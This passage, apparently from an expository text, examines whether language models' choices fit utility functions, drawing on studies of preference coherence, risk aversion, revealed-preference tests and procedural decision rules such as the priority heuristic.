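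Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models made more coherent choices. They checked random triples of outcomes for cycles, which became rarer as models grew and fell below 1% in the largest ones. They also measured held-out accuracy, the share of choices left out of the fitting that the fitted utilities predicted correctly. A prediction counted as correct if the model had more often picked the outcome with the higher fitted utility. This accuracy rose steadily with scale, and the researchers concluded that language models develop value systems as they grow.

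Accuracy may have risen with model size partly because smaller models were less decisive and more often chose an option by its position, which left a utility function little to predict. The low rate of cycles is stronger evidence of consistent preferences, because firm but arbitrary answers would form cycles in a quarter of triples. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities also stayed highly correlated when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions after long software logs. These results support the as-if reading, that the largest models choose much as if they had one ranking of the 500 outcomes.

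### The method on newer models

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure before testing whether the utilities could motivate a model. They used seven newer models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They replaced the single broad list of outcomes with four narrower domains and fitted each model's utilities separately in each, which gave 28 fits. Before fitting, they randomly set aside 5% of the pairs, or 459 to 701 per domain.

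| Domain | Outcomes | Mean held-out accuracy | Lowest of the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved, by religion | 168 | 0.986 | 0.976 |
| Animals saved, by species | 156 | 0.937 | 0.916 |
| Lives saved, by country | 150 | 0.934 | 0.891 |
| Political policies | 136 | 0.921 | 0.889 |

Across all 28 fits, mean accuracy was 0.944 and the lowest was 0.889. The coherence that Mazeika and colleagues reported therefore isn't limited to their list of outcomes or to the models of early 2025.

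The highest scores came from the religion domain, where many of the comparisons were easy. Every model's three top-ranked outcomes there saved 1,000 people, and its three bottom-ranked outcomes saved one. Within a single religion, species or country, the fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number saved. A rule that always picked the larger number would probably also predict many of these choices. But the number saved can't explain the score of 0.921 for policies, which have no such count.

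Zhou and Ackerman collected the choices at temperature 0 and said this matched the earlier protocol, although Mazeika and colleagues had mostly used temperature 1. At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a pair shown once in each order can produce only a clean win or a 50–50 split. The fitted variances then reflect how poorly the choices fit a single ranking, including any tendency to choose by position, rather than how often the model would answer differently if asked again.

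For *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) wrote 144 scenarios of an AI system teaching, based on 48 principles from a panel of education experts. For each principle, one scenario followed it, one was neutral and one contradicted it. GPT-5.1 compared all 10,296 pairs, rather than a sample, ten times each at temperature 1. The fitted utilities agreed with its majority choice in 92.79% of pairs, and 99.78% of sampled triples had no cycles. The utilities were fitted to these same pairs, so the 92.79% measures how well they summarise GPT-5.1's choices and isn't comparable with the held-out figures above.

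### Utilities calculated from attributes

These three studies fitted a separate utility for each outcome. Such a fit can represent any ranking, but it gives no utility for outcomes the researchers left out. A parametric utility function calculates an option's utility from its attributes, as the formula for the dispatching agent does, so a few parameters determine the utility of every option with those attributes.

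Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used a parametric function to measure attitudes to risk. They had 12 language models choose between pairs of investment portfolios. The prompt gave only each portfolio's expected return, from 2% to 18%, and its standard deviation, from 10% to 55%, which measures how widely the returns vary. This produced 170 possible portfolios, to which they fitted one formula:

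utility = return − β × (return² + standard deviation²)

A positive β means the model will give up some return to reduce risk. The researchers also estimated a scale, κ, which has the same role as k did for the dispatching agent. This function needs only β and κ, whereas fitting free values would have required at least one number for each of the 170 portfolios.

The scale has a direct counterpart inside a language model. To produce its next token (a word or part of a word), the model gives every candidate a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster prove that this conversion is mathematically identical to a random utility model with Gumbel errors, in which the logits are the utilities and the temperature sets the size of the errors. The equivalence holds automatically for any single question, so it is not evidence of a stable preference. Testing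 for a stable preference requires checking whether the same β and κ fit the logits across many questions.

For seven open-weight models, the researchers read the logits for "A" and "B" directly. Even a model that always picks the same portfolio has a finite gap between its two logits, so the estimated scale doesn't grow without bound as it did with the dispatching agent. The other five models were proprietary, so the researchers asked each question 20 times at temperature 1 and estimated the parameters by maximum likelihood. They had to hold the temperature fixed because the choices determine only κ divided by the temperature.

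They also showed every pair in both orders. Suppose the portfolio labelled A leads by 3 logits, and when the two portfolios swap labels, the new A leads by 1. Half the difference between these leads, 1 logit, is the preference for the original A, and half their sum, 2 logits, is the advantage of being labelled A. Using logits let them separate preference from position, which pooling the picks would have mixed together.

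All 12 models were averse to risk. The estimates of β ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). The estimates of κ varied far more, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 1.482 for Gemma 4 (31B). Suppose a safer portfolio has a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a riskier one has a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%. The formula gives the riskier one a higher utility if β is below about 0.0076.

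| Model | β | κ | Predicted chance of picking the riskier portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 1.482 | 99% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.311 | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.039 | 49% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.098 | 42% |

Gemma picks the riskier portfolio more often than Qwen does, even though Gemma is more risk-averse. Its larger κ means that its choices follow its utilities more consistently. Someone who compared only the percentages would wrongly conclude that Qwen is the more risk-averse model.

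The estimates depend partly on how the researchers posed the question. When they presented the portfolios in a compact list instead of full sentences, β for Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, and β for Ministral fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. Gemma 4's β barely changed. Allowing four of the models to reason before answering lowered β in two and raised it in the other two. For Llama at least, β seems to describe the model together with a particular prompt, so a single value for its risk aversion would be misleading.

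The fit also depended on the choice of portfolios. The formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' logit gaps on pairs the researchers had selected to estimate the parameters efficiently, but only 48% to 71% on randomly drawn pairs. Most estimates of β changed little. A good fit on carefully selected questions therefore doesn't guarantee an equally good fit on ordinary ones.

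Buchanan and Foster checked whether their method could recover a known preference by training one copy of Llama 3.1 (8B) towards a β of 0.0001 and another towards 0.0045. On new pairs, they estimated 0.000087 and 0.00456. They write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but their reported standard errors put both just outside. The misses are small in practical terms, and the test shows the method works when a model's choices follow the formula.

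If they don't, having few parameters, which makes a parametric function convenient, becomes a weakness. With Ministral's β, the formula rates a portfolio lower as its return rises above about 44%. The researchers asked only about returns up to 18%, so nothing in the data supports this.

The dispatching agent's formula fails even within its original range of pay. Suppose the analyst adds two jobs, one that is two hours overdue and pays €15 and one that is not overdue and pays €20. Any w above 6.67 puts the overdue job ahead by more than €8, but the agent takes the €20 job because it treats a two-hour gap as too small to matter. A lower w could predict this choice, but would get some of the earlier choices wrong.

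## Checking whether one utility function can fit

The dispatching agent's first three choices were A over B, B over C and C over A, and no utility function can reproduce more than two of them. If an analyst enters all three choices, a computer will still fit a utility function, but the result is misleading.

Suppose the analyst uses the same formula as before, utility = pay + w × hours overdue, with a logit scale k. Job A scores 30, B scores 20 + 2w and C scores 10 + 4w. A leads B by 10 − 2w, B leads C by the same amount, and A leads C by twice that amount. The table shows the results for k = 0.5.

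| w | Scores of A, B and C | A over B | B over C | C over A | Likelihood of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30, 28, 26 | 73% | 73% | 12% | 0.064 |
| 5 | 30, 30, 30 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.125 |
| 6 | 30, 32, 34 | 27% | 27% | 88% | 0.064 |

Setting the slope of the log-likelihood to zero confirms that w = 5 is the best value. With x = k(10 − 2w) and σ as the logistic function, the log-likelihood is 2 ln σ(x) + ln σ(−2x), and its slope in x is 2σ(−x) − 2σ(2x). The slope is zero only if −x = 2x, so x must be 0. That means w = 5, unless k is zero and utility has no effect on the choices. Giving each job its own freely chosen utility doesn't improve the fit, because the three leads still add up to zero and the likelihood is still highest when all of them are zero.

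The fit therefore describes the agent as indifferent between the jobs and choosing at random each time, although the agent never errs. If the analyst asked about each pair 100 times, the agent would give the same answer every time, but the fit predicts a roughly even split. The estimate of w would still be 5, so an analyst who published only that estimate would report that the agent values an hour of delay at €5. It is safer to check whether a utility function can fit before interpreting its numbers.

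### Counting cycles

The simplest check is to count how many triples of options form cycles. How informative a low count is depends on the test's power, the probability that it flags a system it should flag. Choosing by coin toss avoids a cycle in 75% of triples, so one triple without a cycle is weak evidence that a utility function fits. Larger sets are harder to pass by chance. Coin tosses produce a consistent ranking of four options 37.5% of the time, of five options 12%, and of six only 2%.

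Agents that choose by coin toss are easy to detect over many triples of options, and *Utility Engineering* reports cycle rates low enough to clearly rule out this behavior in the largest models. The dispatching agent is much harder to detect.

Suppose an analyst draws triples of jobs at random, with lateness anywhere from 0 to 9 whole hours and pay unrelated to lateness. The agent's choices form a cycle only if the middle job's lateness is within two hours of each of the others, those two differ by more than two hours, and pay falls as lateness rises. The lateness conditions hold in 12% of triples, and pay falls as lateness rises in a sixth of those, so only 2% of triples form cycles. If lateness ranged from 0 to 23 hours, the share would be below 0.5%.

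A cycle rate under 1% is good evidence that a single ranking predicts most of a system's choices, but it does not rule out a threshold rule. An analyst who suspects a threshold rule can test for it with triples of options in which small differences on one attribute add up to a large difference.

### Choices from budgets

Economists have a more complete test for a chooser that divides a budget between goods while prices change from round to round. If the chooser buys one basket when it could have afforded another, it reveals that it finds the first at least as good. If the other basket would have left money over, it reveals a strict preference for the first. The choices violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if these comparisons form a cycle that contains a strict preference.

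Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of such choices satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function would have produced all of them. "Well-behaved" means that the function is continuous, rises with the quantity of each good, and does not favour extreme baskets over mixtures of them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that once a system's choices satisfy GARP, no further test of those choices can show that the system was not maximising a utility function.

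*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) notes that detailed data on an individual almost always contain some violations, so researchers measure how serious they are with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, which equals 1 when there are no violations. Suppose a shopper has 100 points to spend. When meat costs 1 point and tomatoes cost 2, it buys 20 units of meat and 40 of tomatoes. When the prices are reversed, it buys 40 of meat and 20 of tomatoes. Each time, the other basket would have cost only 80 points, so each basket appears strictly better than the other. The contradiction disappears if the analyst counts a basket as affordable only when it costs less than 80% of the budget, so the index is 0.8.

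Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5 Turbo. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods. Depending on the domain, these were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They repeated each set of rounds 100 times. According to Andrews, the average index was above 0.997 in all four domains, higher than for people in comparable experiments. The index fell significantly when the researchers stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, although the budgets were the same. It also fell when the model had to choose from a list of 11 baskets.

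In this setting, even a perfect score of 1 doesn't favour the utility function over a procedural model, because one-line procedures can easily achieve it. A model that always spends half its points on each good scores 1, because this maximises the product of the two quantities. A model that spends everything on the cheaper good also scores 1, because this maximises their sum.

Using only two goods also limits what the test can find. As Chen and colleagues note, looking for longer chains of contradictions then adds nothing to looking for contradictions between two choices. No two of the dispatching agent's picks contradict each other, and the cycle appears only when all three are taken together, so a two-good experiment could not have revealed a cycle like that. Andrews suggests testing language models with more goods and more budgets, since their answers are much cheaper to collect than people's.

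Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated two of the domains with four later models. Simulated agents that divided their points at random scored significantly lower than all four models, so the test could distinguish the models from random choice. The table gives the average index for risky assets.

| Model | One round at a time | All 25 rounds in one prompt | Choosing from a list |
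|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |

In human experiments of this kind, the average ranges from 0.881 to 0.980. The two small models matched people when they answered one round at a time but fell below that range when they had to answer all the rounds together. Whether a utility function fits these models therefore depends on how the researcher presents the rounds.

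The evidence on role prompts is mixed. According to Andrews, Wen found in 2025 that telling models to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert substantially reduced their compliance with GARP. Wang and colleagues assigned personas by gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation, and none had a significant effect on the index. An analyst should at least keep the role fixed within a test, because a model that answers as an economist in one round and a biotechnologist in the next may be consistent in each role and still fail overall.

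GARP is also a weak standard for choices that involve risk, because it tests only whether some utility function fits, and that function need not be an expected utility. *Ever since Ellsberg* describes versions of the index for stricter standards. One requires the chooser never to take a gamble when another available gamble is at least as likely to reach every amount and more likely to reach some. Another requires the choices to fit expected utility. A dataset can score 1 on GARP and lower on either of these.

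### One axiom at a time

Other researchers test each axiom separately, which shows where a utility function fails. Buchanan and Foster, whose risk aversion estimates appeared in the previous section, scored their 12 models on six axioms, with 1 meaning full compliance.

| Axiom | What the model had to do | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the permitted labels | 0.758–1.000 |
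| Reflexivity | Give two copies of the same portfolio equal probability | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves from worse than another to better | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Rank three portfolios without a cycle | 0.857–1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, joins the menu | 0.122–0.920 |

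The text of their study gives the lowest transitivity score as 0.957, but their table lists 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Either way, the models ranked the portfolios fairly consistently. The low reflexivity scores come from models that favour one label when the options are identical. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless in itself, since the model gets the same portfolio whichever label it picks.

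The failures of independence are more serious for a fitted utility function. In a logit model, the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their utilities, so adding a third option that nobody should want cannot change those odds. The lowest score, 0.122 for Gemma 4 (31B), corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15. The highest, 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B), corresponds to a change of about 17%. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of the models' preferences is fairly stable but the strength of those preferences is not.

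These scores don't show that Llama's utilities were more stable than Gemma's, because Gemma's logits respond about 38 times as strongly to a difference in utility. Dividing the scores by each model's scale gives a shift worth about 1.8 percentage points of return for Gemma and about 4 for Llama. This conversion is rough because the scores are averages over many menus, but it reverses the models' ranking.

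Tak and colleagues tested whether models' preferences met the four conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that reasoned before answering met the conditions more often than models that didn't. Steering a model towards an emotion, through the prompt or by changing its internal activations, modestly reduced how often it met them. The researchers then estimated utilities only for reasoning models, because they considered the others too inconsistent for the analysis to make sense.

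That order is right, but a high compliance rate on each axiom doesn't guarantee that one function fits all the choices, because the rate is an average over separate questions and the theorem requires the axioms to hold without exception. Andrews also cites a 2026 study by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar that found substantial incoherence in models' preferences, and considers it still contested whether coherent values emerge with scale, as *Utility Engineering* claims.

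### Asking for the same amount in two ways

A stricter test checks the distances between options as well as their order. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran such a test by giving language models a short description of a user's preferences, for example that their main priority is a low fare, and asking for amounts in dollars.

An item query asked for the most that the user would pay for an item. An offer-pair query showed two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. The researchers assumed that the utility of an offer is the item's value minus its price, but made no assumption about how that value depends on the item's features.

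Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $250 for flight X, which costs $200, and up to $400 for flight Y, which costs $300. X is then worth $50 more than its price and Y $100 more, so the model should answer an offer-pair query by raising Y's price by $50. If it lowers Y's price by $20 instead, that answer is $70 away from the one its estimates imply, and it implies that the user prefers X rather than Y.

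Ford and colleagues ran this comparison as one of two local tests. The other checked whether the direct answer for a pair of offers matched the sum of two answers that linked the pair through a third offer. For example, if offer M is $30 ahead of X, and Y is $20 ahead of M, then Y should be $50 ahead of X. They averaged 15 answers to each question and counted a failure when the 95% confidence interval for the discrepancy excluded zero.

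They also ran a joint test on all the answers for one type of item and one description of a user. They found the dollar values for the items that best fit the answers overall, then measured the typical remaining error. Even a perfectly consistent model would leave some error, because its answers vary from one call to the next. To find out how much, they created 2,000 artificial datasets in which the fitted values were exactly right and the answers varied as much as the real ones had, and refitted the values to each. If the real error was larger than nearly all the artificial ones, random variation was unlikely to explain it.

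The audit covered flights, apartments and hotels, with three user descriptions for each. That made nine groups of questions per model, and 4,500 calls. Five of the six models failed the joint test in all nine groups, even after a correction for running nine tests. The sixth, Qwen 3.6, failed it in four. The table gives the average remaining error and the share of local tests that failed.

| Model | Flights | Apartments (monthly rent) | Hotels | Failed: direct against a path | Failed: offer pairs against items |
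|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $16.9 | $38.3 | $109.2 | 68.8% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $7.7 | $47.5 | $104.0 | 53.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | $14.6 | $51.7 | $105.7 | 38.5% | 83.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $10.9 | $73.9 | $127.6 | 39.6% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18.1 | $142.3 | $198.0 | 55.2% | 87.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18.4 | $65.3 | $247.2 | 6.2% | 41.7% |

Qwen failed the fewest tests but had the largest errors for flights and hotels. Each model got the same number of calls per question, so this suggests that Qwen's answers varied more, which made real inconsistencies harder to detect. If so, choosing a model by counting failed tests would favor Qwen because its answers are noisy.

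For flights and apartments, the errors were between 1.6% and 6.1% of the typical price, which many uses could tolerate. For hotels, they were between 18.9% and 44.9%. This gap doesn't show that the models understand hotels less well, because the questions and the number of adjustable values also differed. The hotel questions paired each of three ratings with each of three prices, including half a star for $1,000 a night. Each group of 23 hotel questions had only three values to adjust, while each group of 38 flight questions had 19, which could absorb more of the inconsistency.

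Some discrepancies would change a decision. Offer-pair and item queries favoured different offers by more than chance could explain in 2.1% to 12.5% of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model. Reversals were rarer between direct answers and paths. In an extra test of only four paths, the researchers split a change in one feature, such as travel time, into more and more steps. For GPT-OSS, the gap between the direct answer and the sum of the steps grew from 8.3% of the price with two steps to 36.2% with sixteen. The other models' gaps were also larger with sixteen steps than with two.

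### A consistent order with inconsistent amounts

These failures are compatible with the low cycle rates that other researchers found. Suppose a model rates Y as $20 better than X, Z as $20 better than Y, and Z as $25 better than X. The order is consistent, so utilities of 1, 2 and 3 for X, Y and Z reproduce every pairwise choice. But no set of dollar values reproduces the amounts, because the first two differences imply that Z is $40 better than X. A test that records only which option the model picks can't detect this inconsistency.

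Choice frequencies can also give a consistent order without giving consistent distances between utilities. In the earlier example, the system picked x over y, y over z and x over z nine times in ten each, so the order was consistent, but no logit model matched all three rates. A consistent order is enough to predict which option the system will pick more often. Reporting an exchange rate, or averaging utilities over uncertain outcomes, also requires consistent distances, and a low cycle rate is no evidence of those.

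The Cornell audit's implications for a model's own preferences are less clear, because the models were estimating what somebody else would pay. A model with consistent preferences could still make inconsistent guesses about a stranger's. People also give different valuations when the question changes, so an accurate imitation of a user might reproduce the user's inconsistency. Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, but they propose asking people the same questions to test this. They also asked the models for amounts rather than choices, so their results don't contradict a utility function fitted to choices.

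The audit matters more directly for agents that choose on someone's behalf. If a booking assistant estimates what its user would pay and then picks the best offer, its choice will sometimes depend on which question was used to get the estimate. An analyst could also adapt the method to a model's own choices by checking whether the payment needed to switch it from X to Z equals the sum of the payments needed to switch it from X to Y and from Y to Z.

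This check wouldn't work for every pair of the dispatching agent's jobs, because no amount of extra pay will make the agent choose one job over another that is three hours more overdue. Ford and colleagues assume that some finite payment always makes two offers equally good, so their model excludes such cases.

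## Writing a procedural model

A procedural model can represent a refusal to trade lateness for pay directly, because a rule that stops at lateness never gets as far as pay. To write one for the dispatching agent, the analyst has to fill in five parts:

1. The cues. The agent looks at hours overdue and pay, and ignores everything else about a job.
2. Their order. It looks at lateness first.
3. The stopping rule. It stops at lateness if the gap is more than two hours, and otherwise goes on to pay.
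4. The default. If the pay is equal, it takes the job at the top of the list.
5. The error rate. With probability ε, it takes the other job.

The error rate ε is easy to estimate. If the rule predicts 192 of 200 choices correctly, the likelihood is (1 − ε)¹⁹² × ε⁸, which is highest when ε is 8/200, or 4%. If the rule predicts every choice correctly, the best ε is zero, whereas the logit scale k had no best value for an agent that makes no errors.

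A constant error rate also implies that mistakes are as common in lopsided choices as in close ones. The analyst can check this by sorting the eight misses by the gap in lateness. If most occur at gaps of two or three hours, a threshold that varies slightly from one choice to the next would describe the agent better.

### From two jobs to three

These five parts cover only pairs. Suppose the builder extends the rule so that the agent first eliminates any job that is less overdue than another job on the list by more than two hours, and then takes the best paid of the rest. Offered A, B and C together, the agent eliminates A, because C is four hours more overdue. It keeps B, because C is only two hours more overdue than B. It then takes B over C, because B pays €20 and C pays €10.

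The agent takes B when A, B and C are all available, but takes A when only A and B are. Adding C reverses its choice between A and B, even though it doesn't take C. No fixed utilities can produce both choices, because the first requires u(B) > u(A) and the second requires u(A) > u(B).

Another procedure makes the same choice from every pair of jobs but not from all three. The agent could compare the first two jobs on the list, then compare the winner with the third. It chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, so it takes C if the list is A, B, C and B if the list is A, C, B. The last job wins in every order because the winner of the first comparison always loses to the remaining job. An analyst who collects only pairwise choices can't tell these two procedures apart.

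### Other kinds of rule

The agent's rule for pairs is a lexicographic semiorder. Without the two-hour threshold, it would be a plain lexicographic rule, and the agent would choose C, the most overdue job, when offered all three.

The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed elimination by aspects in 1972. The chooser picks a feature at random, such as "at least three hours overdue", and drops every option that lacks it. It repeats this with other features until one option is left. More important features are more likely to be picked. If "at least three hours overdue" is picked first, only C remains, and if "pays at least €25" is picked first, only A remains. An observer who sees only the choices could easily mistake this for random error around a utility function.

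Satisficing is Simon's rule of taking the first good-enough option without comparing the options with each other. A dispatcher with a €15 minimum takes job A if the list runs A, B, C, and job B if it runs C, B, A.

### The priority heuristic

Most of the argument about whether such rules can replace utility functions has concerned the priority heuristic, which Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed for choices between gambles in *The Priority Heuristic* (2006). For two gambles that each have two possible gains, the full steps are:

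1. Compare the smallest gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, take the gamble with the higher smallest gain. People are assumed to round the tenth to a convenient number, such as 10, 20 or 50.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the smallest gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble whose smallest gain is less likely.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the higher largest gain.

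The researchers chose this order before testing the heuristic. Earlier studies suggested that people care more about outcomes than probabilities and want above all to avoid the worst outcome, so the researchers put the smallest gain first. To decide what came second, they gave 41 students four pairs of gambles in which the probability of the smallest gain favoured one gamble and the largest gain favoured the other. On average, 81% chose the gamble that the probability favoured. The researchers also fixed both thresholds in advance, reasoning that people think in powers of ten.

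In the original experiment, people chose between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000, with nothing otherwise. The smallest gain is zero in both gambles, so step 1 doesn't settle the choice. The chances of getting nothing are 80% and 75%, a difference of only 5 percentage points, so step 2 doesn't settle it either. Step 3 selects the 4,000 gamble, which 65% of people chose.

Multiplying both chances of winning by four gives a choice between an 80% chance of 4,000 and a certain 3,000. A tenth of the largest gain is 400, which rounds to 500. The smallest gains, 0 and 3,000, differ by more than 500, so the heuristic stops at step 1 and selects the certain 3,000, as 80% of people did. Expected utility can't explain both majority choices. If u(0) = 0, the first requires 0.20 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000), or 0.80 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), while the second requires u(3,000) > 0.80 × u(4,000).

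The heuristic can produce a cycle like the dispatching agent's. Tversky tested five gambles, ranging from a 29% chance of $5.00 to a 46% chance of $4.00. Neighbouring gambles differ by only 4 or 5 points in probability, so the heuristic selects the one with the larger prize. The first and last gambles differ by 17 points, so it selects the one with the likelier prize. For each of these pairs, most people made the same choice as the heuristic.

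Brandstätter and colleagues then compared the heuristic with cumulative prospect theory, the later version of prospect theory, on four existing sets of problems. They estimated its five adjustable parameters on one set and used them to predict another. The table gives the share of problems in which each model predicted the majority's choice.

| Problems | Priority heuristic | Prospect theory, parameters from other sets (average) | Prospect theory, fitted to the same set |
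|---|---|---|---|
| 14 simple gambles (Kahneman and Tversky) | 100% | 64% | – |
| 90 gambles with five outcomes (Lopes and Oden) | 87% | 73% | 87% |
| 56 gambles against sure amounts (Tversky and Kahneman) | 89% | 79% | 91% |
| 100 random gambles (Erev and colleagues) | 85% | 82% | 99% |
| All 260 | 87% | 77% | – |

Prospect theory's predictions depended heavily on where its parameters came from. On the random gambles, one set of values predicted 89% of the majority choices, ahead of the heuristic, and another predicted 75%. The heuristic won the contest against prospect theory with borrowed parameters, which is weaker evidence against a version estimated from the same people's choices in similar problems. The score also counts only majority choices, and a rule that predicts what most people choose may not describe how any one of them chooses.

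The heuristic fails badly when one gamble has a much higher average value than the other. Between a 74% chance of 88 and an 86% chance of 19, it selects the second because the chance of getting nothing is 12 percentage points lower. Most people take the first, which is worth four times as much on average. In another set of 450 problems, the heuristic was at least 16 percentage points more accurate than its rivals where the gambles had similar average values, but it was right only slightly more than half the time where the averages differed most.

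Brandstätter and colleagues therefore limit it to difficult choices, in which one average is less than about twice the other. But people would then need a way to recognise a difficult choice before they reached step 1. The researchers suggest that people might estimate the averages, or glance at each attribute for one overwhelming difference.

### Does anyone choose this way?

The heuristic also predicts that a choice that needs three steps should take longer than one that needs a single step. Brandstätter and colleagues timed 121 students and found this difference for gambles with two outcomes (a median of 10.1 seconds against 9.3) and with five (11.8 against 10.3). The effect was weaker for losses and for gambles with dissimilar averages.

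Evidence from information search was less favourable to the heuristic. Johnson and two colleagues reported in *Process Models Deserve Process Data* (2008) that people often moved between an outcome and its own probability, which suggests that they were combining the two. The evidence is mixed, though, because the later experiments by Pachur and colleagues, described earlier, found that people searched in a direction closer to the heuristic's.

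Experiments that changed one attribute at a time gave stronger evidence against the heuristic. In *How to study cognitive decision algorithms* (2010), Fiedler had 50 students choose between imaginary bets on horses. In half of the pairs, the worst outcomes differed by a seventh of the largest prize, enough for the heuristic to stop at step 1 and select the safer bet. The students took the riskier one 73% of the time. In the other half, the difference was a fourteenth, and the heuristic always selected the riskier bet, which the students took 83% of the time. The heuristic therefore predicted about 55% of choices correctly, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some of the pairs had very different average payoffs, which puts them outside the heuristic's stated range, but most did not.

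In *New tests of cumulative prospect theory and the priority heuristic*, Birnbaum (2008) tested lexicographic semiorders as a family. He asked 167 students to choose between a risky gamble that paid $100 or $5 and a safer one that paid $50 or $20. Both gambles in a question had the same chance of paying their higher prize, and he varied that chance between questions.

| Chance of the higher prize in both gambles | Estimated share preferring the safer gamble |
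|---|---|
| 90% | 24% |
| 70% | 41% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 30% | 83% |
| 10% | 87% |

The priority heuristic selects the safer gamble in every row, because $20 exceeds $5 by more than a tenth of $100. Changing the order or threshold wouldn't fix the mismatch, because in any lexicographic semiorder, an attribute with the same value in both options can't affect the choice. The share should therefore be the same in every row. A chooser who weighs prizes by their probabilities would switch, as most students did. The average values never differed by a factor of two, so these choices were difficult by the heuristic's own definition.

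Birnbaum asked every question twice to separate errors from real preferences. If a student errs with probability e each time, independently, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). In one problem, 32 of the 167 students changed their answer, which implies an error rate of about 11%. That is too low to reconcile the results with the heuristic, which predicted that students would choose the gamble whose worst prize was 20 percentage points less likely. Birnbaum estimated that 90% of them preferred the other gamble.

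Prospect theory failed in the same experiment. Birnbaum split some outcomes into two nearly equal ones. For example, a 70% chance of $92 became a 60% chance of $92 and a 10% chance of $90. This made the gamble more attractive, and prospect theory can't explain the resulting pattern of choices with any parameters. The model that predicted the results still weights outcomes and adds them up, but it gives two separate good outcomes more total weight than one combined outcome.

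Birnbaum reports that Brandstätter and colleagues answered his earlier criticisms by saying that people have an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics, and that the critics' problems had prompted people to use other heuristics, such as taking a gamble that is plainly better. Birnbaum designed his new problems to avoid these exceptions. He also objected that nobody had specified how people choose a heuristic. Without that, researchers can explain any failure by adding a new heuristic, so the toolbox as a whole can't be refuted.

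*One-reason decision-making* (Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer, 2008) presents evidence that people often choose between ordinary goods without making trade-offs. It cites a review of 45 studies in which most choices were made this way. People made trade-offs mainly when there were few options and attributes, or after they had eliminated some options. In a study of cameras with seven attributes, 58% of people relied on one attribute and 33% on two.

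That evidence helps explain why the priority heuristic did poorly. Its critics tested pairs of gambles with only a few numbers each, and the defenders' own review suggests that people make trade-offs under those conditions. The heuristic is a poor general account of how people choose between gambles, but simpler rules may still describe choices from long lists. An analyst who shows an AI system only pairs of options with two attributes each could miss such a rule.

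### How many rules does it take?

If choosers switch between rules, an analyst can ask how few rules cover their choices. Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, assembled eight rules for gambles, none of which has a parameter to fit:

- take the gamble with the better worst payoff;
- take the gamble with the better best payoff;
- take the gamble with the better most likely payoff;
- go by the payoffs that contrast most (salience);
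- avoid the largest missed gain (regret);
- avoid the gamble that could fall furthest below its most likely payoff (disappointment);
- always take the left option;
- always take the right option.

For each of a person's choices, Seror finds the rules that would have produced it. He then assigns each choice to one of those rules, concentrating the choices on as few rules as possible, and adds up the squares of each rule's share of the choices. The result is 1 if one rule accounts for every choice.

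In the dispatching agent's original cycle, "take the better paid job" covers A over B and B over C, and "take the more overdue job" covers C over A. The rules cover 2/3 and 1/3 of the choices, so the index is 4/9 + 1/9 = 0.56. Two rules without parameters cover three choices that no utility function fits. But they don't predict the next choice, because the analyst needs the two-hour threshold to know which rule applies.

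In the largest of Seror's three datasets, 686 people made an average of 517 choices each. The average index was 0.545, but the left and right rules alone gave 0.517 because every choice fits one or the other. The other six rules added only 0.028. Salience alone accounted for about 40% of that gain. Adding the most likely payoff raised the share to 71%, adding regret raised it to 82%, and adding the best payoff raised it to 90%. No single rule fit all of any person's choices.

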